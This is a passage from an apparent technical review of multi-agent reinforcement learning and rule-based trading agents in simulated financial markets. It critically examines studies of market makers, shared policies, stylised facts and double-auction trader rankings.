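| Flexible | 2 | Visible | 0.1 | 0.2 |

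With linear policies, prices approach the true value v in every case. Cheridito and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator reproduces price discovery as in Kyle's theory, but the linear form of the policies already accounts for much of the convergence. Suppose β is 0.1, λ is 2 and the price is 300 below v. The informed trader orders 30 units, which raises the price by 60 and leaves a gap of 240, or 80% of the original. Apart from noise, the gap shrinks by the same proportion in every later period. Any positive β and λ whose product is below 1 will close the gap steadily, whether or not the agents have found good values for them. Testing untrained networks with positive β and λ would have shown how much the training contributed.

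The speed of convergence doesn't match Kyle's equilibrium either. There, an informed trader with 20 periods trades slowly to protect its advantage, and Kyle's formulas imply that a little over half of the gap remains after ten periods. At a half-life of 2.4 periods, only about 5% remains. The test therefore confirms only the direction in which prices move. The mismatch does not prove that the learners play badly, because their market makers have different rewards from Kyle's and the equilibrium of this altered game is unknown.

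Prices converge faster with two market makers than with 20. Cheridito and colleagues attribute this to each market maker's greater power over the price. The reward formula supports this explanation, since raising λ, the price change per unit of order flow, increases a market maker's reward much more in a small group. λ was 3.7 to 5.1 with two market makers and 2.3 to 2.9 with 20. But if market makers always gain by raising λ, longer training might have pushed it higher still, perhaps far enough for prices to overshoot the value and oscillate around it. The half-lives may only reflect how much the agents had learned after 1,000 episodes.

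Flexible policies remove the built-in pull towards v. With 20 market makers, a hidden book and an opening price of 700, the half-life is 145 periods, so about 91% of a gap between the price and v would remain by the end of an episode. But the price drifted to its lower limit of 500, and it also did so when the market opened at 1,300. Cheridito and colleagues explain that the informed trader pushes the price down until all the market makers expect it to stay low, then buys large quantities at half their value.

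The reward rule makes this easier, because a market maker gains almost nothing by refusing to go along. Suppose the informed trader buys 1,000 units at the floor, 19 market makers raise their quotes by 1 and the last raises its quote by 100. The simulator gives the last one about half a unit, on which it earns about 52, while the informed trader makes about half a million. If the sellers had to bear the corresponding loss, they would have a strong reason to stop selling at 500.

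The short half-lives for two market makers with flexible policies are misleading. In those four cases, the size of the gap in one period barely predicts its size in the next, and none of the estimates differs significantly from zero. A price that jumped at random between its limits would produce the same numbers, so these markets are not the most efficient in the table.

### Why the market breaks down without an informed trader

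Cheridito and colleagues next trained the buyer with 20 linear market makers and no informed trader. The market makers raised their quotes quickly whether the market opened at 700 or 1,300, and the buyer could do little to reduce its costs.

The buyer needs an average of 50 units per period and noise orders average zero, so total order flow is usually positive. Each market maker gains by raising its quote further than the others. The buyer cannot wait for a better price because leaving units unbought is so expensive. Only the informed trader knows when the price is too high and profits from selling. Without it, the only check on the price is the upper limit of 150% of v. Once the buyer has finished, quotes become more erratic and fall on average.

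Cheridito and colleagues describe the problem as unequal strength: the buyer has no private information to set against the market makers. This is only part of the explanation, because the reward also discourages market makers from undercutting each other. In an ordinary market, a market maker that sold at 1,400 when others were charging 1,450 would win the buyer's orders and make a large profit on an asset worth 1,000. Here a lower quote wins a larger share of the orders but earns a negative reward, since it lies below the average. The breakdown is therefore better evidence about this reward than about what real market makers would do to a buyer with a deadline.

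### Five ways to buy 1,000 units

In the full game, the buyer, the informed trader and 20 market makers trained together. Cheridito and colleagues then froze the informed trader's and market makers' policies and compared five ways of buying. The first three were the buyer's policy from joint training, a TWAP schedule of 50 units per period, and a schedule that follows the market's typical trading volume over the episode (VWAP). The fourth was a formula that gives the best schedule if price impact follows Kyle's equilibrium and does not respond to the buyer. It reduces to TWAP when impact is constant and φ is zero. The fifth was a buyer policy retrained with PPO for 500 episodes against the frozen opponents.

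They measured implementation shortfall as a fraction of the opening price. If the market opens at 700, paying 1,050 on average gives a shortfall of 0.500, and paying the true value of 1,000 gives 0.429. The table shows three of the strategies for an opening price of 700, where a lower shortfall is better.

| Book | φ | Linear: joint training | Linear: TWAP | Linear: retrained | Flexible: joint training | Flexible: TWAP | Flexible: retrained |
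|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 | Bought nothing | 0.627 | 0.597 | −0.236 | −0.182 | −0.248 |
| Hidden | 0.01 | 0.876 | 0.750 | 0.801 | −0.286 | −0.255 | −0.061 |
| Hidden | 0.1 | 0.841 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.000 | −0.282 | −0.200 |
| Visible | 0 | 1.014 | 0.740 | 0.795 | −0.278 | −0.278 | −0.286 |
| Visible | 0.01 | 0.936 | 0.703 | 0.799 | −0.229 | −0.265 | −0.266 |
| Visible | 0.1 | 0.886 | 0.500 | 0.548 | −0.217 | −0.281 | −0.168 |

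Against linear opponents, TWAP had the lowest shortfall of the five strategies in nine of the 12 settings across both opening prices. It beat the jointly trained buyer in all ten settings where that buyer bought anything. With a visible book, φ = 0.1 and an opening price of 700, the jointly trained buyer paid about 1,320 per unit on average, while TWAP paid 1,050.

In the two settings with linear policies, a hidden book and φ = 0, the jointly trained buyer bought nothing. It incurred 10 × 1,000² = 10 million in penalties, whereas buying every unit at the highest permitted price would have cost 1.5 million. Buying nothing was therefore far from a best response to any opponents' behaviour, so the policies were not close to a Nash equilibrium. The buyer may have learned to buy nothing because the simulator limits the fraction it can purchase to between 0 and 1. If the network's output falls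 well below zero, every action the buyer tries becomes "buy nothing" and earns the same penalty, so PPO gets no signal that buying would be better.

The retrained buyer paid less than the jointly trained one in nine of the ten comparable settings with linear opponents, which confirms that the joint policies could have been improved substantially. Yet TWAP beat the retrained buyer in ten of the 12 settings. Some of those differences are small, but a learner that does worse than a schedule it could have copied has not found its best response either, at least where φ is zero and only cost matters.

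When φ is large, shortfall ranks the strategies poorly because it ignores the inventory penalty that the learning buyers were trying to avoid. At φ = 0.1, a TWAP buyer incurs penalties of about 720,000 over the episode. If the jointly trained buyer in the last row of the table had bought evenly over the first 11 periods, its penalties would have been about 420,000. That saving of about 300,000 is larger than the extra 270,000 or so that it paid for the units, so it would have beaten TWAP by its own objective. The evidence for TWAP is clearer at φ = 0, where it paid less than the jointly trained buyer (0.740 against 1.014 with a visible book).

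The ranking changes when opponents are flexible. The retrained buyer is best in five of the 12 settings, TWAP in four, the jointly trained buyer in two and the formula in one. Retraining now beats joint training in only seven settings, and in one it changes the shortfall from −0.286 to −0.061. Cheridito and colleagues conclude that retraining against fixed opponents is worthwhile when agents have more freedom. All four of TWAP's wins come at φ = 0.1, where the measure favours TWAP, so their conclusion looks somewhat better supported than it does from the raw count alone.

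The price limits distort this comparison. With an opening price of 700, the lowest possible shortfall is −0.286, for a buyer that gets every unit at 500. The jointly trained buyer reached that shortfall in one setting and the retrained buyer reached it in another. With a visible book and φ = 0, the three strategies in the table all paid between 500 and 505, so their ranking depends on differences of a few price units near an artificial floor. Some buyers also paid the maximum of 1,500 when the market opened at 1,300. Different limits would have produced different shortfalls and perhaps a different winner.

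The results also vary a lot between markets that should be similar. TWAP ignores φ, so changing φ can affect its cost only through the opponents, which trained alongside a different buyer for each value of φ. With flexible policies, a hidden book and an opening price of 1,300, TWAP paid 1,117 on average when φ was 0, 1,498 when it was 0.01 and 738 when it was 0.1. This sharp rise and fall looks more like a difference between training runs than a response to the buyer's impatience. Thirty test episodes are enough to measure a given set of frozen policies, since most standard deviations are below 0.1, but they cannot show whether training again would produce a similar market. All thirty also used a v of 1,000.

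The formula's shortfall is also odd because it hardly depends on the opponents. With a hidden book, φ = 0 and an opening price of 700, it is 0.807 against linear policies and 0.805 against flexible ones, while TWAP goes from 0.627 to −0.182. Across all 12 settings, the formula's results in the two markets never differ by more than 0.035. Cheridito and colleagues explain the formula's high cost against flexible opponents by noting that it is the only strategy that fails to push the price to its floor. That does not explain why it costs almost the same in a market with entirely different traders. Until this is explained, the formula's poor showing is weak evidence that schedules based on fixed price impact fail against market makers who adapt.

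Cheridito and colleagues attribute the jointly trained buyer's high costs to opponents that learned to exploit its predictable behaviour. But 1,000 episodes may simply have been too few for the buyer to learn its task, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. TWAP, which buys 50 units every period, is also perfectly predictable, but the opponents never trained against it. Its advantage might shrink or disappear if the informed trader and the market makers trained against it for another 1,000 episodes.

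## Many traders sharing one policy

In the ABIDES-MARL experiments, every learner had its own network and learned only from its own trades. Training hundreds of traders this way takes hundreds of networks, so researchers who want many traders usually train one network for all of them. The network receives a trader's observations and its type, which is a few numbers that describe the trader, such as its risk aversion or how much it cares about profit. Each update uses every trader's experience.

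A shared network does not by itself make traders cooperate. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets, trains agents with and without sharing, and in both cases each agent maximises only its own profit. In *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) show that, on average, the shared update picks one trader at random and changes the policy so that this trader would earn more if the others kept the old policy. All the traders then switch to the new one.

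In the Kyle market with two traders and a fixed λ, joint profit is highest when each trader orders 0.53. At that point, either trader would gain by ordering more if the other's order stayed the same, so the update raises the order they share. With small steps, the shared order stops rising at the Nash order of 0.71.

### What sharing fixes and what it rules out

The main benefit of sharing one policy is more training data, because each update draws on every trader's experience and the network can interpolate between types of trader. In an example from Vadori and colleagues, the experience of two market makers with risk aversions of 0.5 and 1 also helps to train one with a risk aversion of 0.6.

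Sharing a policy can fail to stabilize training. When four Kyle traders all switched to their best responses at once, their orders moved further from equilibrium in every round. Those traders had all started from the same order, so they already behaved as if they shared a policy. If their orders differ but average out to the equilibrium, each round of best responses halves the differences. In this market, sharing a policy therefore removes the differences between traders, which would have shrunk anyway, but keeps the error they have in common, which grows.

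Sharing a policy also restricts the outcomes training can reach, because two traders with the same type and the same history of observations must choose each action with the same probability. Suppose two identical market makers each pick one of two stocks to quote, and each earns 2 if it is alone in its stock and nothing otherwise. With separate policies, they can settle on different stocks and earn 2 each. With a shared policy, the best they can do is for each to toss its own coin, which earns them 1 each on average.

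*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses one network for all the agents in a model of an economy, points out that the agents can still behave differently because each agent's own characteristics are among the network's inputs. This applies to agents whose characteristics or circumstances differ. To let identical market makers specialise, one could include a number for each in its type. Vadori and colleagues prove that if the type is only the trader's number, the equilibria under a shared policy are the same as the Nash equilibria of the original game. But the numbers do not show which traders are similar, so the network has less to interpolate from.

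### The dealer market at JP Morgan

Much of the financial work on shared policies comes from JP Morgan. Its researchers first trained a single market maker against different competitors, in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019). Ardon, Vadori and colleagues then trained market makers and their customers at the same time, with each group sharing one policy, in *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (2021). A longer study by Vadori and colleagues appeared in *Mathematical Finance* in 2024.

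These studies simulate a dealer market, such as the one for foreign exchange, in which customers trade directly with market makers. No participant sees all the trades. A market maker can also hedge by offloading part of its holdings on an exchange with a limit order book.

A market maker's reward gives a weight of w to profit and 1 − w to market share, the fraction of customers' trading that it attracts. The profit part includes a penalty of γ times the size of any gain or loss on its holdings from price changes. Suppose a market maker with γ = 0.5 holds 10 units. If the price rises by 0.2, it gains 2, but the profit part increases by only 1. If the price falls by 0.2, it loses 2, and the profit part decreases by 3. If the rise and fall are equally likely, the profit part decreases by 1 on average, so the market maker learns to avoid large holdings.

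Customers have a similar reward, with a trading target in place of market share. In one test with a predetermined price path, the target was to buy in 75% of periods and sell in 25%. A customer with w = 0 met the target whatever the price. Customers with higher w timed their trades better, and at w = 1 they ignored the target, bought low and sold high. A single network learned the whole range because w was one of its inputs and varied from episode to episode.

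Ardon and colleagues trained three market makers with 12 customers who cared only about their targets and between 0 and 12 customers who cared only about profit. As the number of profit-driven customers rose, the market makers quoted worse prices to make up for their losses. When there were only a few profit-driven customers, they traded much more when prices improved, but when there were many, they almost stopped trading because the market makers no longer offered prices worth taking.

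The two studies disagree about skewing, which means shifting both quotes in the same direction to attract trades that reduce one's holdings. Ardon and colleagues found that market makers with fewer connections to target-driven customers skewed more, and explained that these market makers were less sure of getting rid of their holdings. Vadori and colleagues found that such market makers skewed less, and explained that skewing works best when many customers can respond. The experiments differ, so both results could be right. But if opposite results can both be explained sensibly, a sensible explanation for a learned behaviour is weak evidence that it is a best response.

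### When shared learning must settle

A policy is a shared equilibrium if a randomly chosen trader could not expect to earn more by abandoning it while the others keep it. Vadori and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020). They prove that small updates bring the shared policy within any chosen ε of such an equilibrium in a finite number of steps if the game satisfies a condition they call extended transitivity.

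The game must have something like a skill, meaning a score for policies that rises by at least some fixed amount whenever a lone trader improves on the policy everyone is using by more than ε. The score has an upper limit, so these improvements eventually run out. Vadori and colleagues cite chess and tennis as games of this kind. Rock-paper-scissors does not qualify because paper improves on rock, scissors on paper and rock on scissors, so the score would have to rise at every step and still return to where it started.

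The proof covers only market makers. Their customers do not learn, and might, for example, buy or sell at random. The proof also assumes finitely many situations and actions, with a separate adjustable probability for each action in each situation, whereas the experiments use neural networks.

Extended transitivity is a strong assumption even for a simple market. Suppose there are four Kyle traders, with v = 1 and λ fixed at 0.4. If all of them order 0.60, one can raise its profit from 0.024 to 0.040 by cutting its order to 0.20. If all of them order 0.20, one can raise its profit from 0.136 to 0.312 by ordering 0.60. Each order would need a higher score than the other, so no such score exists. Yet these traders reach the equilibrium if they take small enough steps, so the theorem may not apply to many markets in which shared learning works.

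Vadori and colleagues suggest checking the condition by watching the shared policy's reward, which should rise fairly steadily during training and would cycle if the condition failed. They report that the market makers' reward did rise this way. However, the reward is not the same as the score, so it can mislead. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies of any policy earn zero on average against each other, so the reward would stay flat even while the policy cycled. In a Kyle market with two traders, the reward falls from 0.265 to 0.236 as learning moves them from the joint optimum to the Nash equilibrium, even though nothing has gone wrong.

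Another of their measurements suggests that the proof would be hard to extend to customers who learn. They estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the interaction between two learners tends to drive their policies in circles rather than towards a common goal. The score was about 0.6 for a market maker and a profit-driven customer, and close to 1 for a market maker and a target-driven one. When a second market maker joined, the score for the market maker and the profit-driven customer fell to 0.2, while the score for the two market makers was 0.6. Vadori and colleagues interpret this as customers benefiting from competition between market makers.

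### Fitting the population to known facts

A bank that wants to use such a simulation knows some facts about the real market, such as its own market share, but not its rivals' risk aversion. Vadori and colleagues therefore add a learner called the calibrator, which adjusts the population instead of trading. It changes how risk-averse each group of market makers is and how likely they are to be connected to each group of customers. The calibrator's reward increases as the simulated market gets closer to the known facts. It should learn more slowly than the market makers, so that they have time to adapt to each new population.

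One experiment had 10 market makers and 500 customers who traded at random. The targets were a 25% share of trading for one market maker and at least 80% for all ten together, with the rest going to the exchange. If the shares were 20% and 75%, the calibrator's reward would be 1/(1 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Vadori and colleagues compared the calibrator with Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, which used earlier results to choose a new population every 100 rounds of training. The calibrator came closer to the targets and moved towards them more smoothly. In the experiment above, Bayesian optimisation left the market maker with the 25% target losing money, although that market maker could have earned zero by quoting prices that nobody would accept. The population apparently changed too abruptly for the policy to adapt, which suggests that a calibration method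 can keep traders from reaching the equilibrium it is meant to fit.

Many different populations could probably produce the same good fit, because the calibrator in this experiment could adjust 23 parameters to meet two targets. Vadori and colleagues note that a dealer's market share can rise because its competitors have become more risk-averse. If the simulation meets the target for the wrong reason, its predictions about changes such as a competitor cutting its spread may also be wrong.

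### Two hundred traders with different preferences

*Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared policy for 200 traders on a simulated limit order book. It seems to have grown out of *Emergence from Emergence* (2025), which describes the same kind of simulation. A trader's type consists of its risk aversion, its discount factor (how much it values later rewards) and the amount of noise in its estimate of the asset's true value. At each of 2,110 steps, one randomly chosen trader picks the size and price of an order, so each trader acts about ten times per simulation on average.

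To choose how widely the types should vary, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 216 combinations of settings. They kept the combination whose prices were closest to one-minute data for 11 stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and tested it on 11 others.

The traders learned different roles. Patient traders, those with high discount factors, tended to post orders at favourable prices and wait, while impatient traders accepted worse prices to trade at once. Better-informed traders earned more. A trader's behaviour also depended on the rest of the population. When risk aversion followed a bell curve across traders, a trader's order size changed smoothly with its risk aversion. When extreme values were more common, the policy switched abruptly from buying to selling at a certain level of risk aversion.

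Hashimoto and colleagues argue that the roles complement one another, because the traders' total utility fell from 1,017 with the full mix of types to 847 when everyone had the same risk aversion and 862 when everyone had the same discount factor. Giving everyone equally accurate information made almost no difference (1,010).

This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the study defines utility. A trader's utility depends on its total wealth, plus a term for recent returns and minus a penalty for risk. A trader with average starting holdings has a wealth of 21,000. Even if the price moved by 1% per step, the penalty at average risk aversion would subtract only 0.6. Utility therefore mostly measures wealth, and when traders exchange shares for cash at the market price, their total wealth does not change. Total wealth could differ between populations simply because the share price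 ended up higher in one of them.

The reward also penalises traders for market conditions that no single trader controls, namely a thin order book or a price that stays on one side of the asset's true value for a long time. Hashimoto and colleagues observe that prices generally followed the true value, and conclude that the traders had learned this norm together. But since the reward directly favours such prices, the result does not show that traders pursuing only their own profit would produce them.

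The market keeps changing during training even when all traders share one policy. In the published algorithm, each trader collects 1,024 decisions, over about 100 simulations, before an update uses them. Meanwhile, updates based on the other 199 traders' data change the shared policy, so some of the data are out of date by the time they are used. The limit on each update is also loose. An update can gain from raising an action's probability from 0.10 to as much as 0.18, compared with 0.12 at the common setting.

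Hashimoto and colleagues chose a shared policy so that differences in behaviour would come from preferences and not from separately trained networks. They acknowledge that sharing may limit exploration and that the experiences of different types may interfere with one another, and they leave individual policies to future work.

### Do realistic prices validate the traders?

Without a known equilibrium for comparison, researchers often judge simulated markets by stylised facts, which are statistical regularities in the prices of most real assets. Two especially common ones are fat tails, where large price changes happen far more often than a normal distribution predicts, and volatility clustering, where turbulent periods tend to follow turbulent periods. *Development of an agent-based speculation game* (2019) lists 11 such facts and calls reproducing them a prerequisite for a market model.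 *Instability of financial markets by optimizing investment strategies* (2022) requires only fat tails and volatility clustering, not particular values for them, because the values vary between assets and periods.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested four facts. Excess kurtosis measures fat tails and is zero for a normal distribution. The tail exponent should be about 3, meaning a price change twice as large is about eight times as rare. The clustering exponent describes how quickly the link between past and present volatility fades, and should lie between 0 and 1. Trading volume should be higher when prices move more. The table shows the results for real stocks and for five kinds of simulated trader. The last column counts the facts that Hashimoto and colleagues consider matched.

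| Traders | Excess kurtosis | Tail exponent | Clustering exponent | Volume–volatility correlation | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stocks | 7.79 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 4 |
| Zero-intelligence | 1.19 | 3.79 | None | 0.04 | 2 |
| Rule-based, varied preferences | 6.25 | 3.23 | 1.11 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Rule-based, varied and adaptive | 10.38 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Shared policy, varied preferences | 8.65 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 4 |
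| Shared policy, identical preferences | 12.89 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 2 |

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that a realistic market needs both varied preferences and learning. The table gives this some support, but the successes and failures can differ only slightly. An exponent of 2.82 counts as about 3, while 3.23 does not.

However, it gives little support to the particular behaviour the shared policy learned, because traders that behave very differently can pass the same test. The adaptive rule-based traders also match all four facts, and they only shift weight between two simple forecasting rules, towards whichever has worked better recently. The shared policy does come closer to real prices on three direct measures of distance, but the researchers had tuned every model to reduce those same distances on the first 11 stocks. Success on 11 others is a mild test, since most stocks share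 the same stylised facts.

Even zero-intelligence traders, who send random orders, match two of the stylised facts, though which two seems to depend on the simulator. In *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations* (2023), they reproduced volatility clustering but not the link between volume and volatility, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues found the reverse. Adding an intelligent trader to the 2023 market made prices less volatile but otherwise barely changed the stylised facts. Matching these facts is therefore weak evidence that a trader has learned to trade well.

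Even a model without traders can produce both of the best-known facts. Suppose daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of days and 3 on the other 10%. The excess kurtosis is 5.3, not far below that of the Tokyo stocks. If the turbulent days tend to come in runs, volatility clusters as well.

*Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) notes that a model which reproduces the stylised facts provides sufficient conditions for them, but not necessary ones. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), a proposal for a market of bots trained on real traders' records, acknowledges that matching these facts would not confirm that its mechanism is realistic. The facts are more useful for rejecting models, since a simulated market with no fat tails at all is missing something important.

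Traders can produce fat-tailed prices without playing well. In Kyle's one-round market, the equilibrium price moves in proportion to total order flow, which is normally distributed, so the price has zero excess kurtosis. Traders playing the Nash equilibrium would therefore fail the fat-tails test. Traders who could easily earn more by changing their policies might still pass it, so researchers need a separate test for whether any trader has regret.

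Data on how participants respond to one another provide a closer check on behaviour. Vadori and colleagues found that, with profit-driven customers present, a market maker's trading rose faster and faster as its prices became more attractive, a pattern that other researchers had found in HSBC's euro-dollar trading. But modellers choose how many such customers to include, and Ardon and colleagues found that the effect shrinks when there are too many, so this match also depends partly on the modellers' choice of population.

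## How rankings of rule-based traders depend on who else is trading

Hashimoto and colleagues judged rule-based traders by how realistic their prices were. Researchers more often judge a trader by its profit, and many use rule-based traders as the opponents. For about twenty years, researchers also ranked these rules against one another and several times announced a new best trader. The rankings changed when later studies altered the mix of traders in the market or accounted for how long each one takes to respond.

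### The rules and what they quote

Most of these contests use a market design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each trader has a private limit price, which is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept for one unit. A trader's profit is the difference between its limit price and the price at which it trades. In one experiment in *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021), ten buyers have limit prices of 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190, and ten sellers have the same list. Supply and demand balance at a price of about 100. Five buyers and five sellers then trade and earn 500 in total, the maximum possible. A market's efficiency is the profit its traders actually earn as a percentage of this maximum.

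Smith's student traders came close to the equilibrium price within minutes. Gode and Sunder wanted to know how much of this came from the students' intelligence, so they replaced the students with 12 zero-intelligence programs. In their design, described in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004), a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its limit price, and a seller asked for a random amount between its limit price and 200. Prices stayed near the equilibrium, and efficiency was close to that of human traders. When the programs were also allowed to trade at a loss, prices fluctuated and never converged.

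Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's results came mostly from the rules of the auction. Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that this conclusion depended on the limit prices they had chosen. If the supply and demand curves are not roughly mirror images, the average price can be far from the equilibrium. Cliff therefore designed a trader that learns a little, called zero intelligence plus (ZIP).

Suppose a ZIP buyer has a limit price of $1.50, the best bid is $1.30 and the best ask is $1.45. With a profit margin of 10%, the buyer bids $1.35. If a trade happens at $1.25, it could have paid less, so it raises its margin. If a rival bids $1.40, the ZIP buyer lowers its margin to compete. Each adjustment covers only part of the gap, so with a learning rate of 0.3, the rival's bid would raise the ZIP buyer's bid from $1.35 to about $1.365.

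The Gjerstad-Dickhaut (GD) rule estimates the chance that each possible bid will succeed. For a bid of $1.38, it counts the earlier bids at or below $1.38 that sellers accepted and the earlier asks at or below $1.38, and compares them with the bids at or above $1.38 that sellers ignored. If there are seven of the first two kinds and three of the last, the estimated chance is 70%. A successful bid would earn the buyer 12 cents, so the expected profit is 8.4 cents. If the chance is 30% at $1.31, the expected profit is 5.7 cents. Accepting the best ask would earn a certain 5 cents, so the buyer bids $1.38. A later version from IBM, GDX, maximises profit over the rest of the session instead of only the next trade.

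Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which Krishnen Vytelingum introduced in 2006, estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades. If the estimate is $1.40, a buyer with a limit of $1.50 can expect to trade at a profit, so it bids more patiently. A buyer with a limit of $1.35 is unlikely to find a seller, so it bids close to its limit.

The table shows the bids of these traders and of two even simpler ones. The margins for ZIP and AA are examples, since these margins change during trading.

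| Trader | Information it uses | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| Zero intelligence | Its limit price | Random, from $0.01 to $1.50 |
| Giveaway | Its limit price | $1.50, so it buys at once for $1.45 |
| Shaver | Its limit price and the best bid | $1.31, one cent above the best bid |
| ZIP, 10% margin | Recent quotes and trades | $1.35 |
| GD | Record of successful and failed quotes | $1.38 |
| AA, 12% margin | Estimated equilibrium price | $1.32 |

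### The trader that let others bargain

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute began a series of tournaments for trading programs. *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies*, by Rust, Miller and Palmer, compares the 30 programs that took part in 1990 and 1991, whose writers included economists, computer scientists and mathematicians. Each round had one step for posting bids and asks and another for accepting them. The organisers ran hundreds of thousands of games, and Rust, Miller and Palmer describe the resulting allocations as nearly 100% efficient.

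The winning program, from the University of Minnesota economist Todd Kaplan, did almost no calculation. It waited while the others bargained, then accepted the best available price, if that was profitable, once the best bid and ask were close together or time was running out. In the example above, it would wait while the bid was $1.30 and the ask $1.45. If other traders narrowed the gap to $1.40 and $1.42, it would buy at $1.42 and earn 8 cents. This rule earned significantly more than programs that predicted prices statistically or learned from experience.

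Kaplan's trader depends on others to narrow the gap. Chen (2000), in *Toward an Agent-Based Computational Modeling of Bargaining Strategies in Double Auction Markets*, argues that its success would not last if traders could imitate one another. Traders would copy the winner and less profitable ones would leave, until everyone was waiting for someone else to make the first offer and the strategy stopped being profitable. Chen did not simulate this, but Hanifan and colleagues report that market efficiency falls when too many traders wait. The tournament therefore showed that waiting is profitable when most other traders don't wait, which is a weaker result than showing that simple rules beat complex ones.

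Chen also criticises an early attempt to improve on the tournament's programs. In 1994, Andrews and Prager evolved a single seller's program against successful Santa Fe entrants that never changed. This can produce a seller that does well against those entrants, but they had no chance to adapt to it.

### How Adaptive-Aggressive lost its title

Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, describe how the strategy considered best changed over time. In 2001 an IBM team showed that GD and ZIP earned more than human traders in six experiments. In 2002 IBM's designers of GDX suggested that it might be the best published strategy. Vytelingum and colleagues then reported that AA beat both GDX and ZIP, based on about 25,000 simulated sessions. In 2011 De Luca and Cliff found that AA also beat human traders, and suggested that AA might be the best published strategy.

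In a 2015 master's thesis, Daniel Vach varied the proportions of traders using each strategy. When one trader in six used ZIP and the rest used AA, the ZIP traders were 99.5% efficient and the AA traders 88.5%. Vach then tried 25 mixes that contained at least two of AA, GDX and ZIP. GDX did best in 14, AA in ten and ZIP in one.

Cliff followed this up with more than 3.4 million sessions, covering every mix of AA, ZIP, zero-intelligence and Shaver traders for several market sizes. In markets like Smith's, AA did about as well as the others. When orders arrived at random times and the equilibrium price moved the way real prices do, ZIP and Shaver both beat AA. Cliff argued that AA did worse there because it suits markets in which all traders get new orders at the same moment and the equilibrium price rarely moves.

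Snashall and Cliff returned to markets like those in which AA had earned its reputation, with 16 buyers and 16 sellers. They tested every possible mix of four kinds of trader 100 times, more than a million sessions in all. The four were AA, GDX, ASAD (a version of ZIP that also reacts to sudden price changes) and either ZIP or zero intelligence. The table shows average efficiency over all mixes, in per cent.

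| Market | Fourth trader | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable price, orders arrive together | ZIP | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Stable price, orders arrive together | Zero intelligence | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Stable price, orders arrive at random | ZIP | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Stable price, orders arrive at random | Zero intelligence | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Changing price | ZIP | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Changing price | Zero intelligence | 85.1 | 89.8 |

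Snashall and Cliff conclude that GDX reliably beats AA. They have good evidence for this in markets where the price changes, with GDX ahead by four to five points. In the simplest market the gap is less than one point, and the leader changes when zero-intelligence traders replace ZIP traders. AA and GDX follow the same rules before and after the replacement, so their ranking there depends on which third type of trader is present.

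Averaging over every mix also doesn't remove the influence of the population, because it gives each mix the same weight, however unlikely that mix is in practice. The results depend on which four traders are included, too. In stable markets ASAD behaves almost exactly like ZIP, and their average efficiencies in the first test were 70.16% and 70.19%. Snashall and Cliff acknowledge that tests including both ASAD and ZIP may in effect compare GDX with a group of ZIP-like traders.

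### Counting the time it takes to think

In these simulations, the market paused while a trader calculated its quote. Snashall and Cliff found that this calculation took an average of 78 microseconds for GDX, 5 for ZIP and 6 for AA. On a real exchange, faster traders could act more than ten times while GDX calculated one price.

Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, rewrote the simulator so that all traders run in parallel and the market can change while one of them is calculating. They tested four pairs of trader types at 19 ratios, from 1:19 to 19:1, with 500 sessions at each ratio. The type with the higher average profit won the session.

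| Pair | First trader's wins, market waits | First trader's wins, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| AA against zero intelligence | 75% | 78% |
| AA against ZIP | 80% | 46% |
| GDX against zero intelligence | 58% | 45% |
| GDX against ZIP | 69% | 27% |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX, which combines a statistical model with dynamic programming, now lost more often than it won against zero intelligence, a random rule that takes one line of code. Rollins and Cliff give the new order as ZIP, AA, zero intelligence, GDX. They did not test AA against GDX directly, so ranking AA above GDX assumes that AA would beat GDX because it beat zero intelligence, which beat GDX. That inference doesn't always hold for trading strategies.

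The overall percentages do not show how strongly the results depended on the mix of traders. In the parallel market, AA still beat ZIP when AA traders were a small minority, but lost once they made up more than half of the population. GDX beat zero intelligence when GDX was in the minority and lost when it was in the majority. The GDX pattern appeared in both simulators, so it did not come from the new treatment of time.

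The speed results depend partly on how GDX was programmed. Snashall and Cliff wrote their GDX code to be easy to follow, and they point out that look-up tables could make it much faster. A bank that cared about speed would use them. The reversals are therefore better evidence that response time matters than that GDX is a poor rule.

Hanifan and colleagues found that small differences in speed can matter. They let each trader act at a rate proportional to its measured speed, and repeated each test 100 times. Shaver needed 6.9 microseconds and AA 9.5. AA earned significantly more than Shaver when both acted equally often, but significantly less when AA acted at its real speed. Most other pairs showed no significant difference, and AA stayed ahead of the zero-intelligence trader until AA was at least five times slower.

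### A win measures the match

An invented example shows how each trader can do better when it is rare. Suppose trader A earns an average of 2 against another A and 5 against a B, while trader B earns 4 against an A and 3 against another B. In a large population where traders meet at random, their average profits depend on how common A is.

| Share of A in the population | A's average profit | B's average profit | Better trader |
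|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 5.00 | 3.00 | A |
| 25% | 4.25 | 3.25 | A |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 | Equal |
| 75% | 2.75 | 3.75 | B |
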